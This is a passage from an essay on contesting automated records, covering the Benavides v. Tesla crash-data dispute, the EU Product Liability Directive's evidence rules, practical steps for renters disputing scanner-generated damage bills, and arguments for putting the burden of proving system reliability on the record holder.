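In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), Tesla told the plaintiffs it couldn't find crash data that it had. In April 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for his phone. It hit a parked car and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

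Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Years later, a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence that the package had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the package on its servers and denied that it had deliberately hidden anything. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash, and Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million.

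The jury also heard a lot about how Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the data mattered. The case is better evidence of how much effort it takes to test an incident log that only one side holds. The plaintiffs had access to the car's computer, lawyers willing to fight for years and a specialist who knew where to look, all of which the renter of the scratched car lacks.

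#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help people like the Benavides family. It applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Once the injured person has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it clearly. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected.

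If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

The directive wouldn't cover the bill for the scratch, because it provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for money lost only because a report was wrong. The renter could use it if the hire car's automatic brakes failed and injured her. Still, its two steps would suit small disputes, because the claimant has to give only a plausible account before the other party has to produce its data.

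### Disputes too small for lawyers

A renter's easiest protection is a complete set of photographs at pickup and return. She should start with a wide shot that shows the number plate, then photograph each side, the wheels and the roof. If an attendant points out a mark at return, she should wipe it, because many marks that look like scratches on a dirty door come off with a cloth. She should then photograph it again next to a coin and ask the attendant for a written description.

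If a bill arrives, she should dispute it in writing before paying anything, even if she loses a quick-payment discount like those Hertz offered. If the company has already charged her card, she can ask the card issuer to reverse the charge (a chargeback). In the US, federal law lets her withhold the disputed amount of a credit card bill while the issuer investigates a billing error, but she must write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. In the UK, the credit card issuer may share the hire company's liability for breach of contract if the rental cost more than £100.

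A successful chargeback also means that she doesn't have to sue to get her money back. If the company still wants the money, it must go to court and prove that she caused the scratch. A chargeback carries some risk, though, because the company might instead hire a debt collector or refuse to rent to her again.

Tenants in England and Wales have better protection than hire customers. A landlord who takes a deposit normally has to protect it in an approved scheme, which offers a free decision based on the documents if the two sides disagree. The money belongs to the tenant until the landlord proves a claim to it. If a model-written report lists a stained carpet when the tenant moves out, the landlord also needs good evidence that the carpet was clean when the tenant moved in. A hire company can take money from a customer's card before anyone asks it for comparable evidence.

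A policyholder should ask for the source material behind the decision. The caller with the leaking fridge needs the recording in which she said only that she *noticed* the water on Monday. If the insurer still refuses the claim, she can complain to her state's insurance department or, in the UK, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the insurer if she accepts it. If the dispute is only about the amount, many US property policies let each side appoint an appraiser, with an umpire to settle disagreements.

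Regulators seldom have time to investigate a single $400 bill, but complaints help them decide where to look. They can demand thresholds and reversal figures for every customer, which no renter could get alone.

In small claims court, the renter should bring her photographs, her email with the list of requests and whatever the company sent back. The judge won't order an examination of the scanner's software but can ask the branch manager how often the scanner is wrong on dirty cars and what the first draft of the report said. If the manager doesn't know, the judge has a good reason to rely on the photographs instead of the report.

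### Who should have to prove that the system works

The record holder can usually test its system far more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose an independent test of the scanner costs the hire company $60,000, or $12 for each of the 5,000 bills it sends in a year. An expert for the renter might cost $2,000, five times what she could save, so she would do better to pay the bill even if she were certain to win. The company also chose the system and can fix it, so requiring the company to prove that the system works gives it a reason to find errors.

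The strongest objection is Levitt's, that courts would come to a standstill if somebody had to prove every computer reliable. A narrower rule would avoid that by requiring the company to support the scanner's finding only after the renter denied it and gave a specific reason, such as glare in the pickup photograph. Nobody would need to prove that the booking system recorded the right return time unless somebody disputed it. The proof might consist of what the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, called for in a response to the ministry quoted by Westminster Brief: assurance, regular review and disclosure of the technical standards a system applies.

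Small companies would find this harder, since a firm with five vans can't spend $60,000 on a test. It could use its supplier's results if the tests covered similar conditions, or do without the scanner's conclusion and rely on clear photographs and an attendant who inspected the van.

Some renters would also deny damage they had caused, and the company would lose some claims it deserved to win. Currently, other renters pay for damage they didn't cause. A wrong result costs either side about $400, but the company can do much more to prevent one, often just by taking another photograph of the door at pickup.
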